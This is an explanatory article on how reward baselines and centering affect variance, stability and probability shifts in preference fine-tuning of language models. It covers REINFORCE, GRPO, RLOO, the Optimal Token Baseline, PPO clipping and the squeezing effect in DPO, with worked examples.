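# How baselines and reward centering shape stability and outcomes in preference fine-tuning

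## How does preference fine-tuning push some outputs up and others down?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. Developers collect judgements of the model's answers from people, another model or a program that checks results. They then adjust the model to make well-judged answers more likely and badly judged ones less likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made the approach widely known in 2022, and most chat assistants since have gone through some version of it.

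Most versions of preference fine-tuning subtract a number, called the baseline, from each answer's score before adjusting the model. Training then makes answers that scored above the baseline more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities:

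$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the third logit to 1 changes the probabilities to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The first two tokens lose probability even though their logits haven't changed, because the probabilities must sum to 1, and this constraint causes much of the trouble with baselines.

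The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model in training, the situation is the prompt, and the action is the answer. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) sets out the general theory.

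### Where the reward comes from

Few people could grade an essay 7.3 and mean the same thing by it a week later. Saying which of two answers is better is easier, so developers usually collect comparisons and convert them into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

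Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of winning. A 1-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73 per cent, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95 per cent.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design as a language model with a small added output layer that produces a single number, trained to minimize $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time, so the scores are based on fairly noisy judgements.

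The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons. The data therefore don't determine where zero lies.

In mathematics and programming, a verifier can often replace the reward model. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on synthetic training tasks, describes the typical setup, in which the verifier returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Training is supposed to make correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely, but whether a reward of 0 pushes a solution's probability down depends on the update rule.

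### The update

The simplest rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The aim is to raise the policy's expected reward, $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)$. Differentiating, and using the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\; r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, but anyone can sample a few, score them and average the result. Each sampled answer then contributes a step to the model's weights $\theta$:

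$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(r(y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make $y$ more likely. The number $b$ is the baseline. It may depend on the prompt but not on the answer under evaluation. The difference $r(y)-b$ is the advantage. (Textbooks such as Lehmann's reserve the word for the case where $b$ is the policy's own expected reward; practitioners use it more loosely.)

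A positive advantage moves the weights in the direction that makes the answer more likely, and a negative advantage moves them in the opposite direction, making it less likely. The size of the advantage sets the size of the step, so an advantage of zero contributes nothing.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so pushing an answer up or down pushes on every token in it. Some methods train a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token. Simpler methods, as Lambert notes, give every token the same advantage, so they push down a sound reasoning step in a wrong answer along with the rest.

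Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them 7, 8, 9 and 10.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage, no baseline | Advantage, baseline 8.5 | Advantage, baseline 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +7 | −1.5 | −4 |
| B | 8 | +8 | −0.5 | −3 |
| C | 9 | +9 | +0.5 | −2 |
| D | 10 | +10 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Net weight (sum) | | +34 | 0 | −10 |

With no baseline, training pushes up all four answers, and it pushes the worst one 70 per cent as hard as the best. Any probability the four gain together comes from answers that the policy did not sample. (An answer that is pushed up can still lose probability to the other three, because all the probabilities must sum to 1.) With a baseline of 8.5, the average of the four rewards, training pushes A and B down and C and D up, and the pushes sum to zero. With a baseline of 11, it pushes even the best answer down. The ranking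 of the answers and the gaps between them are the same in all three columns. The baseline changes only the dividing line between upward and downward pushes, and therefore the net weight, which is the sum of the signed pushes.

The same arithmetic applies to the checker, which gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. Without a baseline, a wrong answer has weight 0 and contributes nothing to the update. If one answer in four is right and the baseline is the average reward of 0.25, the right answer has weight +0.75 and each wrong one has weight −0.25, so the baseline makes training push wrong answers down.

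Developers subtract a baseline mainly to make the update less noisy. Two common methods, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), compute the baseline from the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

### On-policy and off-policy outputs

The derivation of REINFORCE averages over answers from the current policy. Lehmann distinguishes the policy being trained from the behaviour policy, which produced the data. Training is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. Lambert says that policy-gradient methods are on-policy in their derivation, but most run slightly off-policy in practice.

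Many systems keep generating answers while the policy trains, partly because waiting for every answer to finish leaves expensive hardware idle. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70 to over 90 per cent of the time per training step when the trainer waited. Its own measurements, on shorter answers, were 49 and 58 per cent. When generation and training overlap, the trainer receives stale answers, generated by a version of the policy that is some updates old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the staleness that builds up while an answer is being generated from the staleness that builds up while it waits in a pool for the trainer. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a set-up that always trains on the second-latest batch of samples,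 which makes runs easier to reproduce.

Reusing a batch for several gradient steps has a similar effect, because after the first step the batch comes from an older policy than the one being updated. Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice, and DAPO, a well-known recipe, takes sixteen.

Even a fresh sample can be slightly off-policy, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute probabilities differently. Rounding alone is enough to cause this, since it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives the example of a four-bit number format in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) treats this numerical mismatch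 as a separate problem from staleness, because clipping (explained below) helps with stale samples but fails against the mismatch.

Training on a fixed preference dataset is much further off-policy. Direct losses such as DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) use no separate reward model and train the policy on stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Another model may have written both answers, and the policy might almost never produce either.

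The effect of stale samples seems to depend on how old they are. *DORA* (2026), on a system that lets samples lag by at most three versions, reports a pass rate of 58.9 per cent for fresh answers and 55.6 per cent for answers one version old. The gap vanished when problem difficulty was held fixed, because stale answers tend to be long and hard problems draw long answers. These pass rates measure the quality of stale answers and are only indirect evidence about the model that learns from them. *GAC* (2026) measured the trained models. On Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, existing methods for stale data finished 4 to 5 points below fresh-sample training when samples were 16 updates old. At 32 updates, ordinary GRPO collapsed.

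### Keeping the policy close

Two devices limit how far all this pushing can carry the policy. The first is a penalty for leaving the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from the start of this stage. The trainer replaces the reward with

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model therefore loses $0.69\beta$. The average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so the term is called the KL penalty. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT to keep the policy from over-optimizing an imperfect reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also justifies the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is only trustworthy on text similar to its training data. Opinions differ on how much the penalty does.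 Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001 and said the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now turn it off.

The second device deals with off-policy samples. The importance ratio $\rho$ is the probability of an output under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Multiplying each update by $\rho$ restores the correct average: an answer that had probability 0.01 when the model wrote it, and has 0.02 now, counts double. The price is noise, because the ratio can become enormous for rare outputs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the usual compromise, known as PPO, which maximizes

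$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once an output with a positive advantage is more than 20 per cent likelier than it was at sampling, the push up stops. Once an output with a negative advantage has lost more than 20 per cent, the push down stops. Which limit applies depends on the sign of the advantage, and so on the baseline.

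Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit, though a single task brought the second average below zero. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because the ratio is still 1. Lambert observes that many language-model runs take only that one step per batch.

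### When the dividing line matters

Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the average update unchanged when outputs are freshly sampled from the model being trained. Marek and Ryabinin found that the choice of baseline affected stability when the samples came from a slightly different model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, and generated the answers with a copy whose weights they had perturbed. When they never updated the copy, training was stable only with rewards of +1 and 0, which push no outputs down. When they kept refreshing the copy from the model being trained, rewards centred on the group average were the most stable and +1/0 the least. These results come from one small model on one toy task.

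Pushing outputs up and pushing them down have different limits, partly because a log-probability has a maximum of 0 and no minimum. As an answer nears certainty, training has less room to raise its log-probability, but it can always lower the log-probability of a disfavoured answer further. When the policy samples its own answers, it soon stops producing a disfavoured answer, so training stops pushing that answer down. In a stored dataset, the same answer reappears on every pass, so training can keep pushing it down however unlikely it has become. When does pushing down disfavoured outputs overwhelm pushing up favoured ones, and how much does this depend on the baseline?

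## Why subtract a baseline if the average update stays the same?

A REINFORCE update averages over a few sampled answers, so it depends on which answers the policy generates. A different sample would give a different update, perhaps in the opposite direction. The average update over all possible samples equals the true gradient, and the variance measures how widely individual updates vary around that average. A well-chosen baseline reduces the variance without changing the average.

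### The proof, and where it fails

Let $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the direction in weight space that makes answer $y$ more likely. Subtracting $b$ from every reward subtracts $b\,s(y)$ from the update for each sampled answer. On average this comes to nothing:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,s(y)\big] &= b\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \\
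&= b\sum_y \nabla\pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \\
&= b\,\nabla 1 = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line holds because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. The argument applies to each prompt separately, so $b$ may differ between prompts. It also applies to each token, given the tokens before it, so $b$ may change from token to token within an answer.

The first line takes $b$ outside the sum, and this is only legitimate if $b$ is the same for every answer. In the extreme case $b(y) = r(y)$, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. A milder case is common in practice. If the trainer uses the average reward of a group of $N$ answers, that average includes the reward of the answer it is judging. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, put the resulting bias at order $1/N$ and call it negligible. (RLOO avoids it by leaving the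 judged answer out of the average.)

The first line also works only because the $\pi$ in front of the fraction cancels the $\pi$ in the denominator. If another model $\mu$ generated the answers, the sum becomes $b\sum_y \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\nabla\pi(y \mid x)$, which is generally not zero, so the baseline changes the average update as well as the noise.

### Control variates

Statisticians had the same trick long before reinforcement learning did. Suppose you want the average of a noisy quantity $f$, and you know the exact average of a related quantity $\varphi$. You can average $f - \varphi$ over your samples and add the known average of $\varphi$ back at the end. The term $\varphi$ is a control variate, and its effect on the noise is

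$$\text{Var}(f-\varphi) = \text{Var}(f) - 2\,\text{Cov}(f,\varphi) + \text{Var}(\varphi)$$

Subtracting $\varphi$ reduces the variance if $f$ and $\varphi$ rise and fall together closely enough for the middle term to outweigh the last one. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a baseline is a control variate with $f = r\,s$ and $\varphi = b\,s$. The average of $\varphi$ is known to be zero, so nothing has to be added back. A badly chosen $b$ increases the noise because $\text{Var}(\varphi)$ grows with the square of $b$.

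### The baseline with the least noise

The update is a vector with one entry per model weight, so its variance here means the sum of the variances of the entries. For a single sampled answer,

$$\text{Var} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\,\|s\|^2\big] - \|\nabla J\|^2$$

The second term is the squared length of the true gradient, which doesn't depend on $b$. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives

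$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\|s\|^2\big] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

This is an average of the rewards, with each answer weighted by how often it occurs times its squared gradient length $\|s\|^2$. Answers with long gradients move the model's parameters further for a given advantage, so they contribute most of the noise. The best baseline is therefore close to the rewards of these answers, even if that makes the advantages of the others larger.

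The optimal baseline $b^*$ equals the average reward plus $\text{Cov}(r, \|s\|^2)/\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$. If reward and gradient length are unrelated, this second term is zero and the average reward is optimal. In a policy with a softmax output they are usually related, because unlikely outputs have longer gradients. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) observe in *Beyond variance reduction* that the covariance typically turns negative during training, because the well-rewarded outputs become the likely ones. The average reward is then higher than $b^*$.

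Any other baseline costs an extra $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$ of variance. The penalty is a parabola, so small errors are cheap and large ones expensive.

### Two answers, three baselines

Suppose a policy writes answer A, with reward 10, 20 per cent of the time and answer B, with reward 7, the other 80 per cent. Its only weight, $\theta$, is the logit of A, so the probability of A is $\sigma(\theta) = 0.2$. Then $s(A) = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and $s(B) = -0.2$. The true gradient is $0.2 \times 10 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 7 \times (-0.2) = 0.48$, which is positive, so the policy should write A more often.

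The average reward is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 7 = 7.6$. For the optimal baseline, the squared gradients are 0.64 and 0.04, so

$$b^* = \frac{0.2 \times 10 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 7 \times 0.04}{0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.04} = \frac{1.504}{0.16} = 9.4$$

| Baseline | Update if the policy writes A | Update if it writes B | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.00 | −1.40 | 0.48 | 14.14 |
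| Average reward, 7.6 | +1.92 | +0.12 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Optimal, 9.4 | +0.48 | +0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

With no baseline, four samples out of five move the weight in the wrong direction, and a rare large step from A outweighs them. Estimating the gradient with a standard error of 10 per cent would take about 6,100 samples without a baseline and 225 with the average reward as baseline. With the optimal baseline, one sample is enough because both answers give the same update.

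Adding 100 to both rewards raises the variance without a baseline from 14 to about 1,915. The other two rows stay the same because their baselines also rise by 100. Reward models have an arbitrary zero point, so this sensitivity alone is a good reason to subtract a baseline.

The perfect score in the last row is possible only with two outputs. With three or more, the gradients of a softmax policy don't all lie along one line, so no single baseline can make all the updates identical.

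The optimal baseline in the example is the average reward with the two probabilities swapped, or $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 7 = 9.4$. If training raises the probability of A to 80 per cent, the average rises to 9.4 and the optimal baseline falls to 7.6, below the average, in line with the pattern Chung and colleagues describe.

### From Williams to robot arms

In 1984, Richard Sutton experimented with comparing each reward to a running average, and suggested the average reward as the natural comparison. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that subtracting such a baseline does not change the expected update if the baseline is independent of the sampled output. He added that his analysis gave "no basis for comparing various choices" of baseline, though people generally believed that comparing rewards to a baseline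 helped.

Peter Dayan had already found the swapped-probability rule for two outputs, and his experiments favoured it over the average reward as a baseline. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013; first appeared in 2001) rederived Dayan's rule and proved that the long-run average reward is the best constant baseline for a different kind of task, one that goes on indefinitely and gives distant rewards almost full weight. A language model that gets one reward for one answer is closer to Dayan's case.

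Greensmith and colleagues derived the general formula for the minimum-variance baseline and showed that the extra variance grows with the square of a baseline's distance from that optimum. They also showed that a perfect prediction of future reward, which many methods train a second network to approximate, isn't always the best baseline. Peters and Schaal (2008), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills with policy gradients*, used policy gradients to train a seven-jointed robot arm to hit a baseball. In robotics, an erratic update can damage the machine. Chung and colleagues cite both papers for the minimum-variance baseline. This baseline had reached language models by 2022, when *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* gave a short proof that the mean reward is not the optimal constant to subtract.

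Hardly anyone used it on large models, though. Computing $\|s\|^2$ exactly takes a separate backward pass for every sample, while averaging the rewards takes almost no extra computation.

### Does the noise matter for language models?

In 2024 there was a good case that subtracting a baseline mattered less than textbooks implied. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that REINFORCE's reputation for unstable training came from policies that started from random or weak weights. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its samples differ less and its updates should be steadier.

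They tested this with PPO on Llama-7B, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data. PPO trains a value network to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. A setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage relies on those predictions and how much on the actual reward. The predictions vary less than the rewards but can be wrong, so a low $\lambda$ reduces variance but adds bias. They tried $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell, so the noisiest setting, $\lambda = 1$, did best. Plain policy gradient also had a higher win rate than PPO in comparisons judged by GPT-4, with 70.4 per cent to PPO's 67.6 on summaries and 52.3 to 32.0 on dialogue with Llama.

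This is evidence against accepting bias to reduce variance, but a proper baseline adds no bias. Every method in the comparison used some baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues got their best results from RLOO, which sampled four answers per prompt and computed each answer's baseline from the other three. It won 77.9 per cent of the summary comparisons, against 70.7 per cent for REINFORCE with a running average of all past rewards. RLOO also saw more answers per prompt, so the gap can't all be credited to the better baseline, but the result gives little reason to think that noise no longer mattered.

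The answers in the Llama dialogue runs were also short, averaging about 40 to 60 tokens with REINFORCE, RLOO and plain policy gradient, while reasoning models now write thousands. The gradient $s(y)$ is a sum with one term per token, and a single reward at the end multiplies the whole sum. If the terms are unrelated, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the length of the answer, and if they tend to point the same way, it can grow with the square of the length.

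### The Optimal Token Baseline

Li and colleagues aimed to make the minimum-variance formula practical to compute for long answers, with a separate baseline at each token position. Some steps in their derivation are much better justified than others.

Li and colleagues begin with the exact optimal baseline for position $t$, which contains a cross term for every other token in the answer. Each cross term measures how closely the two tokens' gradients align. Computing these terms would require storing a gradient as large as the model for every token. To avoid this, they assume that gradients within one answer broadly agree in direction and that the advantages within it tend to share a sign. Under these assumptions, the cross terms reduce to the answer's total "energy", the sum of $\|s_j\|^2$ over all its tokens $j$.

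Next they replace the total energy with the energy spent so far, $W_t = \sum_{j \le t}\|s_j\|^2$, on the assumption that answers to the same prompt have similar amounts still to come. The baseline at position $t$ is then

$$\hat B_t = \frac{\sum_i G_t^{(i)}\,W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}$$

where $i$ runs over the answers in the group and $G_t$ is the reward still to come, which is simply the final reward if there is only one.

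In the last step, Li and colleagues make the energies easy to compute by replacing each token's $\|s_t\|^2$ with the squared norm of the gradient with respect to the logits, $1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This requires only probabilities that the model has already computed. For a three-token vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, the value is about 0.2 if the model picks the most likely token and 1.3 if it picks the least likely. The substitution is sound for the network's final layer, because normalization keeps the other factor in the gradient nearly constant, but it is an assumption for the remaining layers.

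The weak step is the replacement of total energy with energy so far. With a single reward at the end, the formula before that step gives the same baseline at every position, which is the group's rewards weighted by total energy. Li and colleagues also tested this version, as a competitor called the Optimal Global Baseline (OGB), and it eventually collapsed. Their algebra also implies that the best baseline early in an answer is close to the plain group average, a component that the final formula drops. So the theory doesn't really explain why the per-token version should do better, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

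These experiments used two math settings. Qwen3-8B-Base answered in a single turn, while Qwen2.5-7B could write and run Python code over up to five turns. Both models trained on about 17,000 problems, with 16 answers per prompt, a limit of 8,192 tokens, and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Each update used a new batch, so the training was on-policy apart from small numerical differences between the generation and training software.

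The competing methods learned for a while, then failed abruptly. The length of the gradient surged, and scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell at the same point. In the tool-use setting, most collapsed within about 100 steps. The Optimal Token Baseline (OTB) kept a steady gradient throughout. The table shows the best score each method reached during training, as a percentage averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

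| Method | Baseline or other change | Single turn, AIME 2024 | Single turn, AIME 2025 | Tools, AIME 2024 | Tools, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | group average | 31.4 | 25.3 | 27.6 | 18.5 |
| RLOO | average of the other answers | 29.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| OPO | rewards weighted by answer length | 35.3 | 27.3 | 29.9 | 20.8 |
| OGB | rewards weighted by total energy | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
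| SimpleTIR | filters out invalid tool-use answers | – | – | 37.9 | 26.7 |
| OTB | rewards weighted by energy so far | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

Peak scores make the methods that collapsed look better than they were, because they leave out the collapse. They also make some gaps look more reliable than they are. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 32 attempts at each make 960, and OTB's lead over OGB in the single-turn setting amounts to two correct attempts. The gaps in the tool-use setting are much larger, and there staying stable for longer clearly led to higher scores.

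OTB trained about as well with 4 answers per prompt as with 32, which cut total tokens by 66 per cent in the single-turn setting and 68 per cent with tools. Smaller groups give noisier updates, so this result is consistent with OTB reducing noise. OTB also stayed stable with a 14-billion-parameter model and with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Weighting by answer length made both OGB and OTB collapse early. Within a group, longer answers had less energy, so length was a poor substitute for it.

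Noise may have accompanied the collapses without causing them. A rival explanation is the small mismatch between the generating and training software. Li and colleagues added two standard corrections for this mismatch to GRPO, one that caps large importance ratios and one that discards the affected tokens. Both helped in the single-turn setting but failed with tools. OTB stayed stable in both settings, and the mismatch itself stayed small, which makes it hard to attribute the collapses to mismatch alone.

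Energy weighting changes the balance between pushes up and pushes down as well as the variance. *Optimal Token Baseline (OTB)*, a page in the documentation of verl, an open-source training framework that now includes the method, describes it as giving noisy regions less weight. The formula does this only indirectly, by moving the baseline. In the earlier example of one right answer in four, suppose each wrong answer has three times the energy of the right one. The weighted baseline is then 0.1 instead of 0.25. The right answer gets an advantage of +0.9 and each wrong one gets −0.1, for a net weight of +0.6 instead of zero. Switching from GRPO to OTB may therefore change the net weight as well as the noise. Chung and colleagues found on small problems that two baselines with identical variance can still lead to different final policies.

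## What happens to the other outputs when the pushes do not balance?

In the example with one right answer in four, weighting rewards by energy raised the net weight from zero to +0.6. A nonzero net weight shifts the whole distribution, including outputs the policy never sampled, and the softmax determines how far each output moves.

### The net-weight identity

Suppose every possible output $i$ has its own logit $z_i$, and training can change each logit separately. Let $a(y)$ be the signed weight on output $y$. This is its advantage if it appears once in the batch, and zero if it doesn't appear. The direction that makes $y$ more likely is

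$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1-p(y) & \text{if } i = y \\ -p(i) & \text{if } i \neq y \end{cases}$$

Pushing up one output therefore raises its own logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that output's probability. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), a paper on which tokens deserve credit for a correct answer, derives the same rule for a single token under GRPO. Multiplying by $a(y)$ and adding up over all outputs gives the change in each logit after one step of size $\alpha$:

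$$\Delta z_i = \alpha\,\big[a(i) - a_{\text{net}}\,p(i)\big], \qquad a_{\text{net}} = \sum_y a(y)$$

The first term is the output's own push. The second is a side effect of all the pushes and depends on them only through their sum, the net weight. An unsampled output has only the second term, so its logit falls if the net weight is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and rises if it is negative. The rise is proportional to the output's current probability, so a negative net weight most increases the logit of the most probable unsampled output.

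With fresh samples, the baseline's effects on the two terms cancel on average, consistent with the earlier proof. They are not guaranteed to cancel with a stored pair of answers, because both answers appear equally often no matter how likely the policy is to write them.

### A preferred output that loses ground

Suppose a policy gives probability 0.90 to an output that isn't in the training batch, 0.09 to a preferred output and 0.01 to a rejected one. The preferred output has reward +1, the rejected one −1, and the step size is 1. In the last two columns, the order is unsampled, preferred, rejected.

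| Baseline | Weight on preferred | Weight on rejected | Net weight | Logit changes | Probabilities after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.90, +1.41, −0.51 | 49.4%, 49.8%, 0.8% |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0, +1, −1 | 78.4%, 21.3%, 0.3% |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | +0.90, +0.59, −1.49 | 93.1%, 6.8%, 0.1% |

We get the last row by multiplying each old probability by $e$ to the power of its logit change, then dividing by the total. The products are $0.90 \times e^{0.90} = 2.214$, $0.09 \times e^{0.59} = 0.162$ and $0.01 \times e^{-1.49} = 0.002$, which add up to 2.378. The second output's new probability is therefore $0.162/2.378$, or 6.8 per cent.

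The preferred output has a positive weight in that row, and its logit goes up. Its probability still falls from 9 per cent to 6.8 per cent because the logit of the unsampled output goes up more. The unsampled output gains 3.1 percentage points, 2.2 from the preferred output and 0.9 from the rejected one. The break-even baseline in this example is about 0.39, and any higher baseline makes the preferred output less likely.

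If the baseline is too low, training no longer suppresses the rejected output effectively. At a baseline of −0.5 the output's probability barely declines, and at −1.5 its weight turns positive and its probability rises to 1.8 per cent. A positive net weight also takes probability from the unsampled output, which is a loss if that output was a good answer that nobody graded.

### The squeezing effect

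A downward push on an unlikely output moves probability mainly to the output that was already most likely, and it can take that probability from outputs that nobody meant to change. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that, in a simple softmax classifier, the output pushed down always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains some.

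What happens to the rest depends on the shape of the distribution, and the net-weight identity gives a simple test for small steps. If the only push is a downward one on output $k$, another output $i$ gains probability when

$$p(i) > \sum_j p(j)^2 - p(k)$$

Suppose four outputs have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so the sum of their squares is 0.365. If the last output is pushed down, another output must have a probability above 0.365 − 0.05 = 0.315 to gain. Only the most likely output does, and even the 0.30 output loses probability. If the most likely output is pushed down instead, the threshold is negative and the other three all gain. A downward push therefore concentrates probability most strongly when the distribution is peaked and the pushed output is already improbable.

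Ren and Sutherland found this pattern in a test with 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. When only a few classes were likely, pushing down the most likely one moved its probability to the other likely ones. Pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the most likely class and lowered all the others, including the other likely ones. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when several outputs dominate, pushing one of them down moves its probability mainly to the other dominant outputs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the squeeze in plain softmax regression, without a language model.

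### From one token to a whole answer

The identity describes one step, on one token, with separate logits. Each of these conditions matters.

A second step on the same pair, with the baseline still at +0.5, lowers the preferred output's probability from 6.8 to 4.9 per cent. But the probabilities change after every step, and with some losses the weights do too, so determining where long training on stored outputs ends up requires a separate limit theorem.

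A language model computes separate logits for each context, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far, so weights that balance for a pair of answers may not balance in each context. DPO gives the preferred and rejected answers equal and opposite weights, which balance in every context the two answers share, up to and including the one where they first differ. After that, every context along the rejected answer receives only downward pushes. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses this to explain why squeezing persists in DPO even though the pushes cancel in the one-step calculation. The same reasoning applies to a group of answers with a group-mean baseline.

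Ren checked the idea on a toy model that predicts each token from the one before, using a 16-token vocabulary and random training sequences. Upward pushes alone made the model's predictions flatter. Adding equally strong downward pushes on other sequences of the same length made them more peaked. Because all the contexts shared one output layer, the test can't distinguish squeezing within a context from spillover between contexts.

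The identity's main limitation is that it leaves out spillover, which occurs in real models because their logits all depend on shared parameters. Balancing the weights on the pushes removes the decline caused by a negative net weight, but a push against one answer can still make another answer less likely if their internal representations are similar. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes this effect on correct answers under GRPO.

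### Tests on stored preference pairs

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 stored preference pairs. During DPO they tracked the probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. By the end, nearly all of these had become less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. Over eight passes through the data, this sum rose from −113 to −63. Ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers had raised their log-probability from −130 to −90.

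That is good evidence that the predictions became more peaked, but weaker evidence that squeezing was the cause. Ren and Sutherland reselected the most likely tokens at each measurement, so the sum doesn't show that the tokens that were most likely early on were the ones that gained.

If the damage comes from pushing down improbable answers, making those answers more probable first should reduce it. The second experiment tested this by training Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO. The sum for the most likely tokens then dropped at the start of DPO and stayed lower than in the standard procedure, and other answers lost probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, the modified model won 69 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 47 per cent for each judge before DPO.

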